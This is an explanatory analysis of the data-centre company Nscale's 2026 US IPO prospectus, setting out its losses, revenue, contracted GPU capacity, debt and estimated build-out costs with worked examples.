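# Nscale's losses, spending and financing as disclosed in its 2026 IPO prospectus

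## What is Nscale, and what did it file?

Nscale is a London company that builds data centers and rents out the computing power inside them. Its chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the type used to train and run most AI models, and they come mainly from the US chipmaker Nvidia. Companies whose main business is renting out GPUs are called neoclouds, and the best known, CoreWeave, is already publicly traded. On 18 September 2026, Nscale filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for an initial public offering in New York, and it filed an amended version on 12 November. The two documents give the fullest public view so far of the company, which lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, while most of its data centers were still to be built.

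### From crypto mining to AI

Nscale began inside Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner from Melbourne. Its founder, Josh Payne, had once worked in coal mining, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Mining bitcoin and training AI models both require a large, cheap supply of electricity and a building that can remove the heat. Arkon spun Nscale out in 2024. By October 2025, Nscale was operating an AI data center in Norway on 30 megawatts (MW) of hydroelectric power (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The industry measures data centers by power because power, more than floor space, limits how many chips a site can run.

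*Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) describes a reorganization in May 2026 that put a new English holding company, Nscale Limited, above both the AI business and its former parent, Arkon Energy. The public would buy shares in Nscale Limited, under the name Nscale plc.

Nscale rents out whole physical servers or virtual slices of them. It also offers software that distributes jobs across many machines and a service for running finished models. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) raised $2 billion from investors at a valuation of $14.6 billion and described its business as "vertically integrated AI infrastructure", meaning that it wants to own the land, power supply, buildings, chips and software. The Next Web reported that Nscale agreed to buy the software firm Anyscale for about $1.65 billion. Nscale's largest project, the Monarch campus in West Virginia, is meant to run entirely on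 its own power plant and grid.

So far, Nscale's vertical integration is mostly a plan. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counted five Nscale facilities in operation in September. Four were colocation sites, where Nscale puts its servers in a data center it shares with other organizations. But most of the capacity that Nscale has signed up to deliver is at its own sites, which account for about 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW), compared with 165 MW for colocation, according to *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) from the Russian trade site ServerNews.

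### Why a GPU cloud spends before it earns

In a hypothetical example that doesn't use Nscale's figures, a customer signs a five-year contract for 1,000 GPUs at $1.5 million a month. The payments over the full term add up to $90 million. This is the total contract value, and the supplier can announce it on the day of signing.

The supplier now has to spend $10 million to find a site, secure a power connection and fit out a building. It spends another $50 million on chips, servers and network equipment, which it then installs and tests. All this takes a year, during which staff and other preparations cost $2 million. Service and the monthly payments start only after this work is done.

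| Illustrative figures, $ million | Year of building | First year of service |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 60 | 0 |
| Revenue | 0 | 18 |
| Staff, electricity and other running costs | 2 | 3 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 10.5 |
| Operating result | −2 | +4.5 |

The $60 million is capital expenditure, money spent on long-lived assets. The company pays it in the first year, but accountants spread the charge against profit over the time the assets are expected to last. The yearly share is called depreciation. If the chips last five years and the site twenty, yearly depreciation is $10 million for the chips and $0.5 million for the site. Revenue minus running costs and depreciation gives the operating result, which is called an operating loss when it is negative. Interest and changes in the value of financial instruments are non-operating items, which appear further down the accounts.

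The supplier has spent $62 million by the time the customer first pays. It then takes in $15 million a year after running costs, so it needs a little over four of the contract's five years to recover its outlay, and longer if it borrowed the money and owes interest. If the supplier assumes the chips will last only four years, their yearly depreciation rises to $12.5 million and operating profit falls from $4.5 million to $2 million, but the cash coming in stays the same.

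Growth makes the accounts look worse for a time. Suppose the supplier has one such cluster in service and three more under construction. The first earns $4.5 million, preparations for the others cost $6 million, and the company reports an operating loss of $1.5 million, even though each cluster should make an operating profit once it runs. An operating loss alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a young GPU cloud's business is sound, because a supplier that had priced its contracts too low would also report a loss at this stage.

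In the meantime, the contract protects the supplier against a fall in demand. Nscale describes its contracts as take-or-pay, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). Under such a contract, the customer owes the $1.5 million a month whether or not it uses the chips. The supplier still bears the risk of late delivery, because the customer owes nothing for capacity it has not received, and Nscale's contracts add penalties for delay, as EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) explains. One Nscale project, at Glomfjord in Norway, was already six months behind schedule in mid-October.

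Nscale's own projects follow the same order of events. In August 2026 it arranged loans of about $3 billion for sites in Texas and North Carolina, mainly to pay for GPUs and their networking, storage and cooling (Nscale, 2026). Projects take less time in leased space. In November 2025 Nscale agreed to rent 15 MW in Iceland from the data center operator Verne, and the first half of that capacity took three months to install, according to the trade article *Nscale and Verne complete first phase of AI GPU deployment in Iceland*. The work involved 128 racks of equipment and more than 20,000 cables.

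### How much exists and how much Nscale has only signed

Nscale sorts its capacity into "active", where service has started, and "contracted", where a customer has signed and the service is still to come.

| | 31 August 2026 | Amendment of 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active GPUs | about 25,000 | about 50,000 |
| Active and contracted GPUs | about 461,000 | about 461,000 |
| Active sites | 5 | 7 |
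| Power at active sites | 55 MW | not disclosed |

Press accounts disagree on whether the 461,000 includes the GPUs already running. Deutscher wrote that Nscale had deployed 25,000 and had "another" 461,000 on its books, which would make 486,000. EconoTimes counted the 25,000 among the 461,000, which is almost certainly right. Nscale labels the larger number "active and contracted", and the total stayed the same when the active count doubled in the autumn, as it would if GPUs moved from contracted to active. On that reading, about 5% of the GPUs were in service at the end of August and about 11% by mid-November, with some 411,000 still to come.

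Many of those chips will be Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin model. The Next Web counted 194,000 of them in the total of nearly 289,000 before Nscale signed its large contract with the AI developer Anthropic in late August. Nscale has only just begun to run this generation. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* covered the first machines to go live, at a site that Nscale did not name.

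The 55 MW reported by ServerNews, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, is a sound figure for what Nscale was running at the end of August. The Next Web gave its capacity as 831 MW "today", but that figure mostly covered capacity Nscale had promised. At 55 MW, each of the 25,000 active GPUs would have 2.2 kilowatts, a believable amount for a chip and its share of the server and cooling. At 831 MW, each would have 33 kilowatts. Dividing 831 MW among the 289,000 GPUs that were active or contracted at the time gives 2.9 kilowatts each, close to what the September filing implies for the whole order book. That order book covers 461,000 chips and 1.37 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026), or about 3 kilowatts per chip.

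Nscale has not disclosed the power capacity of its seven active sites. If the new chips draw about as much power as the old ones, 50,000 GPUs would need roughly 110 MW. That would be rapid growth in ten weeks, but well short of the target Nscale set in 2025, which was to have 250 MW commissioned by the last quarter of 2026.

According to Deutscher, the five sites running in September were in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, and 11 more projects were under way. "Ireland" looks like a slip for Iceland, where the Verne site is. Nscale (2026) said a February 2026 loan would finance European deployments in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. The two sites that opened in the autumn were probably among the 11 projects, which would leave nine in development.

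### The prospectus and its amendment

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1 if it is a first-time seller. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its accounts and the terms of the offer. SEC staff comment on the filing, the company responds with amendments, and the sale can go ahead only after the SEC declares the statement effective. Nscale submitted its first draft confidentially on 17 February 2026 and three more between May and August, as Rijo found in the SEC's records. The 18 September version was the first available to the public.

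The prospectus contains accounts for 2024 and 2025, interim results for the six months to 30 June 2026, and the terms of the largest customer contracts. The accounting firm KPMG audited the accounts for the two full years. Nscale may present two years of accounts, rather than the three required of a larger or older company, because it counts as an "emerging growth company" under US law.

The audit covers the period when Nscale was small. Revenue was $19.1 million and $33.0 million in the two audited years, then $140.6 million in the next six months. That last figure and the $1.02 billion loss for the same six months come from the interim results, which the audit doesn't cover. This is ordinary practice and not a sign of trouble.

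The amendment of 12 November adds estimates for the period to 30 September. Nscale estimates revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, which implies about $167 million in the third quarter, more than in the first half. Nscale had not finished closing its books for the quarter when it filed, and warned that the final amounts could differ materially. KPMG has neither audited nor reviewed the estimates, as EconoTimes noted. The amendment also updates the cash, debt and order book. Of the $105.8 billion in active and signed contracts, about $6.4 billion was active, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*.

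Neither version gives a price for the shares. In September, Nscale left the price range, the number of shares and the proceeds blank, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) rightly called standard for a first filing. The same article predicted that a later amendment would fill the gaps, but the November amendment still omitted the price range and the share count. Without them, nobody can work out from the filing how much money Nscale would raise or how it values itself. Nscale has yet to sell any shares. People familiar with its plans now expect the sale in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, according to a 3 December press report relayed in Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026).

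## Why did Nscale lose $1.02 billion on $140.6 million of revenue?

Running the business cost Nscale far more than customers paid, which produced an operating loss. Nscale also had a non-operating loss, which was about as large over the first nine months of 2026. Interest on its reported debt was too small to explain most of this second loss. The most likely cause, though unconfirmed, is that investors held rights to Nscale shares, and Nscale had to record a non-cash loss as those rights became more valuable.

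### The first-half accounts

Rijo took revenue and two cost lines from the filing's summary accounts. The net loss for the first half of 2025 comes from 金融界's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO 拟募资最高30亿美元 Anthropic豪掷450亿美元锁定算力* (2026).

| $ million | First half of 2026 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 140.6 | 10.4 |
| Cost of revenue, before depreciation | −189.6 | −7.8 |
| Left after direct costs | −49.0 | +2.6 |
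| Product and technology | −51.3 | −7.9 |
| Everything else, net (by subtraction) | −919.8 | −363.6 |
| Net loss | −1,020.1 | −368.9 |

"Everything else" covers administration, depreciation, non-operating items, tax and any share-based pay not already included in the lines above it. Nscale's half-year amounts for each of these items, its half-year operating loss and its own explanation of the rise in costs could not be found.

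The two known cost lines exceeded revenue by $100 million, which accounts for about a tenth of the net loss. The combined line accounts for the other nine tenths.

Nscale had already lost $78.2 million in 2024 and $761.8 million in 2025, according to 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO*. Its loss was 23 times revenue in 2025 and about seven times revenue in the first half of 2026.

### Where the revenue came from

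EconoTimes reported that Nscale attributed much of the increase in revenue to GPUs that began operating at sites in Portugal and Norway during the half-year. The quarterly figures reflect this timing. Revenue rose from about $37 million in the first quarter to more than $100 million in the second, according to investor materials described in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. The filing's half-year total implies about $104 million for the second quarter, which is consistent with those materials.

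Nscale also became less dependent on one customer. Its largest customer supplied 73% of revenue in 2025 and 52% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Revenue from its other customers rose from about $9 million in all of 2025 to about $67 million in the first six months of 2026. Revenue from the largest customer also grew, from about $24 million to $73 million, though it may not have been the same company in both periods.

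Anthropic's contract for the Monarch campus contributed nothing to these figures. Anthropic signed it in August, and the campus's first 2 gigawatts are due in the first half of 2028, according to 金融界. Dina calls Anthropic Nscale's biggest customer, which makes sense by contract value but is little evidence of who was paying Nscale in early 2026.

### Why direct costs exceeded revenue

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing the service. For a GPU cloud, it typically includes electricity, rent for colocation space, network connections and the staff who keep the machines running. Nscale's cost of revenue was $1.35 for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, excluding depreciation on the GPUs.

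The full-year figures in Rijo's table make it possible to work out the second half of 2025 as well.

| | Revenue, $ million | Cost of revenue, $ million | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19.1 | 12.8 | $0.67 |
| First half of 2025 | 10.4 | 7.8 | $0.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 22.6 | 37.8 | $1.67 |
| First half of 2026 | 140.6 | 189.6 | $1.35 |

Until mid-2025, Nscale's revenue covered its direct costs. In the second half of that year, costs nearly quintupled while revenue roughly doubled. In early 2026, revenue grew faster than costs. A company opening several sites at once would show this pattern, since each site costs money before its customers start paying. Accountants also generally spread the cost of an ordinary lease evenly from the day the tenant gets access, so rent can reduce profit even while the landlord charges nothing.

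Low prices could also explain the shortfall. The half-year total can't distinguish between the two explanations because it doesn't show when the costs were incurred. If Nscale's direct costs were level at about $95 million a quarter, it lost about $58 million on its service in the first quarter and made about $9 million in the second, once the new sites were earning. But if costs rose in proportion to revenue, Nscale was still losing money on each dollar of sales in June, and growth alone wouldn't fix that. A separate cost of revenue for the third quarter, when more of the new capacity was in service, would help show which explanation is right.

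Spending on product and technology rose from $7.9 million to $51.3 million. This line is usually mainly engineers' pay and software development costs. Some of the increase probably pays for software that doesn't bring in much revenue yet. The planned purchase of Anyscale can't explain the increase, because Nscale agreed to the deal only in July.

### How large was the operating loss?

The filing gives an adjusted operating loss of 199% of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 185% a year earlier, according to 信報財經新聞's *美股IPO丨輝達持股 Nscale申請美國IPO* (2026). Those percentages work out to about $280 million and $19 million. Adjusted figures leave out costs that companies consider unusual or that use no cash, most often share-based pay, so the ordinary operating loss was probably larger.

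About $100 million of the $280 million comes from the direct and technology costs already described. The remaining $180 million or so would be mainly administration and depreciation, if Nscale's adjusted measure includes depreciation, as operating measures normally do. Depreciation could easily be a large part of it. If each GPU costs $50,000, including its share of servers and networking, and lasts five years, a fleet of 25,000 would depreciate by $125 million every six months. The actual charge was probably lower, since many of the GPUs entered service partway through the period.

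For the nine months to 30 September, the November amendment gives the ordinary operating loss. These figures, which EconoTimes reported, are preliminary and unaudited.

| $ million | Nine months of 2026 | Nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 307.5 | 21.3 |
| Operating loss | −837.5 | −67.6 |
| Non-operating items and tax (by subtraction) | −854.4 | −365.7 |
| Net loss | −1,691.9 | −433.3 |

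Operating costs therefore came to $1,145 million in the nine months of 2026, or $3.72 for every dollar of revenue, down from $4.17 a year earlier. The ratio improved only slightly even though revenue had grown more than fourteenfold, and the adjusted measure for the first half worsened slightly. On either measure, Nscale was still far from the size at which its revenue would cover its costs.

The nine-month figures also put limits on the first-half operating loss. If Nscale made an operating loss in the third quarter, as seems almost certain, its first-half operating loss was below $837.5 million. It was probably at least the adjusted $280 million. So between $183 million and $740 million of the $1.02 billion loss came from items below the operating line. Even the low end exceeds Nscale's first-half revenue.

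The same reasoning gives a much narrower range for the first half of 2025, when at least $301 million of the $368.9 million loss was non-operating. Most of Nscale's loss was therefore non-operating well before its large projects began.

### Interest explains little of the non-operating loss

Nscale owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June 2026, according to Dina. At 10% a year, interest on the average of those two balances would be about $5 million over six months. Even at 20%, it would be about $11 million, or 1% of the net loss.

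Some financing costs don't depend on the debt balance. In February, Nscale signed a $1.4 billion delayed-draw term loan, which lets it borrow in stages. Lenders commonly charge a fee on the undrawn part of such a loan. A fee of 1% a year on the full amount would have added about $5 million by the end of June. Leases can also carry interest, but only very large lease obligations would bring the total into the hundreds of millions.

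Interest matters more in the third quarter, because debt reached $5.5 billion by 30 September. If Nscale had owed that much for the whole quarter at 10%, interest would have been about $138 million. The true figure should be lower because Nscale arranged much of the borrowing only in August and September. Accounting rules also count some of the interest on construction loans as part of the asset's cost, which keeps it out of the loss until depreciation begins. Even at the full $138 million, interest on the reported debt would account for only about a sixth of the nine-month non-operating loss.

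The timing of the losses also points away from interest. Subtracting the shorter periods from the longer ones gives this sequence:

| $ million | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 10.4 | 368.9 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 10.9 | 64.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 11.7 | 328.5 |
| First half of 2026 | 140.6 | 1,020.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (preliminary) | 166.9 | 671.8 |

Revenue barely changed between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, but the loss grew fivefold. Rent, wages and interest on a small debt don't normally rise that much in one quarter. A large grant of shares to staff or a change in the value of financial instruments could cause such a jump.

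### How a rising valuation can create a loss

Young companies often raise money by selling a right to future shares. Suppose shares are worth $10 each, and an investor pays $100 million for the right to receive 10 million of them later. A year later, new investors buy shares at $25, so the right is now worth $250 million. If the company treats the right as a liability, it must increase that liability from $100 million to $250 million and record the $150 million difference as a loss.

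The company hasn't paid anything. When it issues the shares, the liability disappears and shareholders' equity rises by the same amount. The loss still reflects a cost to the existing owners, who have given up shares worth $250 million for $100 million in cash. If the share price had fallen instead, the company would have reported a gain.

This happened at Sharon AI, a smaller AI cloud company. Sharon AI (2026) reported a loss of $423.8 million for the second quarter of 2026, of which $400.4 million came from convertible notes that gained value as its share price rose. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization were $0.6 million.

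Nscale had at least two instruments that could have worked this way. It raised $433 million before its March 2026 funding round through a "simple agreement for future equity", or SAFE, under which investors pay now and receive shares at a later funding round. It also issued warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, to Nvidia as part of its 2025 Series B round, according to 金融界.

The size of any loss on the SAFE depends on its terms. If it gave investors a 20% discount on the next round's share price, $433 million would buy shares worth $541 million, and the loss would be at most $108 million, which is less than the smallest possible non-operating loss for the half-year. If the SAFE instead capped the price investors would pay, a sharp rise in Nscale's valuation could have made the loss several times larger. A SAFE normally turns into shares at the next funding round, so this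 one probably stopped affecting the accounts in March.

The warrants could have kept producing losses for longer. At the $14.6 billion valuation Nscale announced in March, 1% of the company was worth $146 million. By September, Nscale was seeking a valuation of up to $35 billion in its share sale, according to 证券时报, which would make 1% worth up to $350 million. Warrants over a few percent of the company could therefore gain hundreds of millions of dollars within months. The convertible notes Nscale agreed on 15 September came too late to affect the first half, but they could have added to the loss in the last two weeks of the third quarter.

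This explanation has two weaknesses. Accounting rules require revaluation only for some SAFEs and warrants. The rest count as equity, and changes in their value don't affect the income statement. Revaluation also doesn't explain the non-operating loss in the first half of 2025, because Nscale didn't complete its Series B until September and raised the SAFE later. An older convertible instrument would explain it, but so might a one-time financing cost. Revaluation is still the best explanation for most of the non-operating loss, because the amounts are too large and too uneven to be interest.

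### CoreWeave's loss at its listing

CoreWeave also listed after a large loss. In 2024, the year before its March 2025 listing, it lost $863 million on revenue of $1.9 billion. It made an operating profit of about $324 million, but then recorded charges of about $756 million for changes in the value of financial instruments and about $361 million for interest.

Nscale's operating result was very different from CoreWeave's, though their non-operating losses may well be similar. CoreWeave's revenue already exceeded its operating costs, including depreciation. Nscale made an operating loss of $837.5 million in nine months, so it would still have made a large loss if every non-operating item had been zero. CoreWeave's 2024 revenue was also about six times Nscale's for those nine months.

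### What changed in the third quarter

Third-quarter revenue was about 60% higher than in the second quarter. The net loss was about $672 million, up from an average of $510 million a quarter in the first half. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $7.26 in the first half to $4.03 in the third quarter.

This shows little about whether the underlying business improved, because the quarter's operating loss is unknown. If the adjusted operating loss had stayed at 199% of revenue for all nine months, it would have reached about $612 million, which is $226 million less than the reported operating loss. Share-based pay and other costs excluded from the adjusted figure could explain the difference, in which case the trend may be stable. Operating costs could also have jumped in the third quarter as Nscale prepared more sites.

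If the 25,000 GPUs active at the end of August had run throughout the quarter and brought in all of Nscale's revenue, each would have earned about $3 an hour. At that rate, the roughly 50,000 GPUs active by mid-November would bring in about $330 million in a full quarter. The newer chips may rent for a different price, and many of them started too late to contribute much in 2026. Still, revenue should rise substantially in early 2027 even if Nscale opens no more sites, though depreciation will also rise as the new machines enter service.

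### How much of the loss used cash

Most of the direct costs and much of the technology spending were probably paid in cash, apart from rent recognized early and any share-based pay. These two expenses together exceeded revenue by $100 million in the first half. Administration also used cash, but depreciation and any change in the value of warrants or a SAFE did not.

The adjusted operating loss of $280 million probably includes depreciation and leaves out share-based pay. If so, day-to-day operations used between $100 million and $280 million of cash in six months, or 10% to 27% of the net loss. This range is rough because late payments from customers would raise the amount, advance payments would lower it, and the adjusted figure may leave out some cash costs, such as legal fees for the share sale.

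The net loss is therefore a poor guide to how quickly Nscale is using up its money. It overstates the cash used in daily operations and leaves out most of what Nscale pays for new GPUs and data centers.

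## How much is Nscale spending on data centers and GPUs?

By the end of June 2026, Nscale had raised about $3.8 billion from shareholders and lenders, so it had spent at most roughly that much by then. Judging by the cost of its campus in Narvik, Norway, the capacity Nscale had signed but not delivered by the end of August would cost much more, between $26 billion and $32 billion, not counting the Anthropic campus in West Virginia. Landlords will pay part of that.

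### Spending so far

The most direct evidence of Nscale's spending on data centers and GPUs would be the cash it paid for property and equipment, its deposits with suppliers, and the value of its assets still under construction. The main press accounts of the prospectus don't give any of these figures for 2025 or the first half of 2026.

They also leave out Nscale's purchase commitments, which are binding orders for equipment that hasn't arrived. A company records no debt for such an order until delivery, but it normally lists the amounts and due dates in the notes to its accounts. The total of these commitments may be the most important missing number, because Nscale still had about 436,000 GPUs to bring into service at the end of August.

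Nscale's equity and debt suggest a ceiling of about $3.8 billion on this spending. ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026), citing the data firm Dealroom, put the equity raised before the share sale at $3.7 billion. Nearly all of it had arrived by March, and debt at the end of June was $137.4 million. Operating losses used up some of this money, but Nscale could have spent more than $3.8 billion if customers paid in advance or suppliers gave it credit.

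Nscale had spent little of the money on finished data centers of its own. Of the 55 MW running at the end of August, 48 MW was in rented data centers and 7 MW was at its own sites, according to ServerNews.

Spending probably accelerated after June. Debt reached $5.5 billion by the end of September, though some of the borrowed money may not have been spent yet. The November amendment showed a "significant increase" in short-term spending forecasts, according to a Wall Street Journal summary on Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026). The summary doesn't give the amount.

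### The main projects outside West Virginia

Most of the chips for these projects are Nvidia's GB300, from its Blackwell generation, or the newer Vera Rubin.

| Project | Power | GPUs | Stage | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW planned | more than 30,000 Rubin | under construction in August 2026 | $790 million loan; $3.5 billion estimated cost of the first part |
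| Sines, Portugal, first order | about 20 MW | 12,600 GB300 | probably in service, at least in part | none |
| Sines, second order | 200 MW | more than 66,000 Rubin | due from late 2027 | €695 million for infrastructure and a building |
| Ward County, Texas | 200 to 275 MW | about 104,000 | due from the third quarter of 2027 | loan of up to $1.85 billion |
| Madison, North Carolina | up to 40 MW | unknown | conversion of an existing site | loan of up to $1.2 billion; $865 million colocation contract |

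#### Narvik

Narvik is the best example of what a complete site costs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers using satellite images and company disclosures, projects in *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) that the site will have 92 MW of power for computing equipment in the last quarter of 2026. It puts the capital cost at $3.5 billion, or $38 million per MW. Epoch AI thinks it likely that Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them.

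A bank loan for Nscale's Norwegian campus helps separate the cost of the building from the cost of the chips. Nscale arranged $790 million for the campus in spring 2026. The loan package includes an option on another $790 million for a 115 MW expansion, but the lenders haven't committed to it, according to Intelligent CIO Europe's *Nscale secures US $ 790 million for Norway AI data centre buildout*. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* gives the planned size as 230 MW, so the first $790 million presumably covers the first 115 MW.

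That works out to $6.9 million per MW, which is plausible for a building with its power and cooling systems but far too low to include GPUs. The power figures are also consistent, since 92 MW is left for computing if cooling and other building systems use a fifth of the 115 MW.

| First part of Narvik | Cost, $ billion | $ million per MW of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | 0.79 | 9 |
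| GPUs, servers and networking (by subtraction) | 2.71 | 29 |
| Total | 3.50 | 38 |

The building's share is probably somewhat higher, because banks rarely lend the full cost of a project. If they lent 70% of the cost, the building would cost $12 million per MW and the equipment $26 million.

Microsoft is adding more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs at Narvik after OpenAI dropped a plan to rent there, according to a CNBC summary on Stock Analysis. If those are the only chips in the first part of the campus, the equipment costs about $90,000 per GPU. A plausible figure for the older chips that made up most of Nscale's fleet in mid-2026 is much lower, at $50,000 per GPU.

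#### Sines

In Portugal, Nscale puts its GPUs in a data center owned by another company, Start Campus. The first order was for 12,600 GB300 chips using about 20 MW, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. The Next Web (2026) reported that Nscale later promised Microsoft more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs at the same site. The Energy Mag gives late 2027 as the start date.

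The second agreement also includes €695 million for shared infrastructure and a second building of 200 MW, according to Data Centre Review. The building seems sized for the order of 66,000 chips, since it would give each one about 3 kilowatts, close to the average for all the capacity Nscale has signed. But the €695 million is only about €3.5 million per MW, well below the Narvik loan per MW, so it may not cover the whole building. Start Campus may pay some or all of the €695 million and recover the cost through rent.

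No cost for the chips has appeared. At $90,000 each, 66,000 of them would cost about $6 billion.

#### Ward County and Madison

Nscale arranged two loans, mainly to buy equipment, of up to $1.85 billion and up to $1.2 billion. Deutscher wrote that Nscale would spend the first amount to build the Ward County data center and the second to upgrade the one in Madison, but neither amount is the total cost of a project.

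Nscale plans to install about 104,000 GPUs in Ward County, according to The Energy Mag. At $50,000 to $90,000 per GPU, the equipment would cost between $5.2 billion and $9.4 billion. The $1.85 billion loan comes to about $18,000 per GPU, so it would cover between a fifth and just over a third of that cost. The rest would have to come from other borrowing, shareholders' money or advance payments by customers.

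Accounts of the site's size also differ. Deutscher puts it at 200 MW, Computer Weekly at 234 MW and the research firm Sacra at 240 MW. Nscale's own figure, about 275 MW for the computing equipment alone, is the best guide to the current plan. It may be higher because some of the order was switched to Vera Rubin chips, which use more power. According to Computer Weekly, service is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. It is unclear how far construction has progressed.

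Nscale rents the Ward County site from Ionic Digital, so Ionic may pay some of the building costs. Microsoft had an option on another 700 MW there, according to Sacra, but Reuters reported in early November that Microsoft would not exercise it. That expansion would have required more than $20 billion at Narvik's cost per MW. Losing it reduces both how much Nscale has to raise and how much it can earn.

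The Madison loan comes much closer to the cost of the equipment. It provides $1.2 billion for 40 MW, or $30 million per MW, which is almost the same as the equipment cost at Narvik, although the loan also covers converting the site.

The loan doesn't cover the use of the building. In December 2025 the data center company WhiteFiber announced a 10-year, 40 MW colocation agreement with Nscale in North Carolina, worth about $865 million. The location and size match, so this is almost certainly the Madison site. Together, the loan and the colocation payments come to about $2.1 billion, over 70% more than the amount reported in the press.

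### The bill for capacity already signed

Nscale had 1,370 megawatts (MW) of active and contracted capacity at the end of August. Excluding the 55 MW already running and the 460 MW for Anthropic, about 855 MW remained to be delivered. At $38 million per MW, that would cost about $32 billion.

This calculation assumes that Nscale's power figures count only the power for computing. If they also include cooling, the cost at Narvik is $30 million per MW and the total falls to $26 billion. GPUs and other equipment would account for $20 billion to $25 billion of the total, and Nscale normally has to pay for those even where it rents the building.

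The estimate is based on one site, whose cost Epoch AI modeled from outside, so it could easily be off by a third. It would be too high if other sites use older chips and too low if they have more expensive power connections. Still, the $5.5 billion Nscale owed at the end of September would cover only about a fifth of the estimated cost, even if all of it were available for these projects.

### How the spending reaches the income statement

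Nscale can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for GPUs without immediately recording an expense. It records deposits as assets because the supplier owes Nscale the GPUs. When the GPUs arrive, it moves their cost into assets under construction. Depreciation starts only when the GPUs are ready for use.

Most of Narvik's $3.5 billion would therefore stay out of the income statement until the campus opens. Some costs, including staff, rent and part of the interest, would appear there during construction.

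Once a data center opens, the yearly depreciation charge depends mainly on how long Nscale expects its GPUs to last. Companies state this useful life in their accounting policies, but the main press accounts of the prospectus don't give Nscale's. CoreWeave uses six years. The table applies three possible GPU lives to the Narvik estimate and assumes the building lasts 20 years.

| Useful life of equipment | Equipment, $ million a year | Building, $ million a year | Total depreciation, $ million a year |
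|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 680 | 40 | 720 |
| 5 years | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| 6 years | 450 | 40 | 490 |

If the chips are depreciated over five years, the first part of this campus would add $580 million a year in depreciation, nearly twice Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Depreciating them over six years instead of four would improve the annual operating result by $230 million. If the chips then became obsolete after four years, Nscale would have to write off their remaining value at once.

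Nscale expects its profit margins to rise as its sites fill up, because costs such as engineering will stay mostly the same, ServerNews reported. That assumption is reasonable for engineering, but depreciation grows with every GPU that enters service. A $50,000 GPU with a five-year life costs about $1.14 an hour in depreciation, and a $90,000 one costs $2.05. Nscale's revenue in the third quarter was roughly $3 per GPU-hour. It will have to earn considerably more than that on the newer chips to have the same share of revenue left for electricity, staff and interest.

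### Anyscale and the West Virginia land

Nscale has also agreed to buy Anyscale, whose software spreads AI jobs across thousands of GPUs. The deal was worth about $1.65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report listed by Stock Analysis, and about 200 employees would join Nscale. The companies expected to complete it later in 2026, and Stock Analysis still described it as pending in mid-November.

Coverage of the deal doesn't include the split between cash and shares, which affects Nscale's building plans. An all-cash payment would exceed the whole Madison loan. An all-share payment would preserve cash but give Anyscale's owners stock worth 11% of Nscale's March valuation of $14.6 billion, or under 5% of the $35 billion valuation it was seeking in September.

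Nscale will probably record most of the price as software and goodwill. It would spread the cost of the software over several years. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets, and it reduces profit only if the acquired business loses value.

In its other large purchase, Nscale agreed in March to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), which owned the West Virginia project (Nscale, 2026). The site covers up to 2,250 acres in Mason County and has state certification for a microgrid, a local power network that can run independently of the public grid. The energy developer Fidelis had been planning the project since 2021, according to CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject*. The purchase has probably closed, since Nscale signed Anthropic as a customer for the site in August. Neither the announcement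 nor the trade coverage gives the price.

The investment firm 8090 Industries backed AIPCorp and also co-led Nscale's $2 billion funding round that same month, so it had an interest on both sides of the purchase. US prospectuses must disclose large transactions with major shareholders and other insiders. If 8090's stake is big enough, the filing should show the price and whether Nscale paid in shares.

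Whatever Nscale paid was mainly for land, permits and plans. ServerNews puts the cost of building the campus and its gas power plant at about $70 billion.

### What could raise costs or delay the sites

Chip supply is the clearest risk in the filing. Nvidia owns shares in Nscale but has no duty to fill Nscale's orders first, charge it less or supply it early with new chips, according to the November amendment, as Dina reported. A 10% rise in equipment prices would add $2 billion to $2.5 billion to the cost of the 855 MW. Nscale would have to absorb the increase unless its contracts let it charge customers more.

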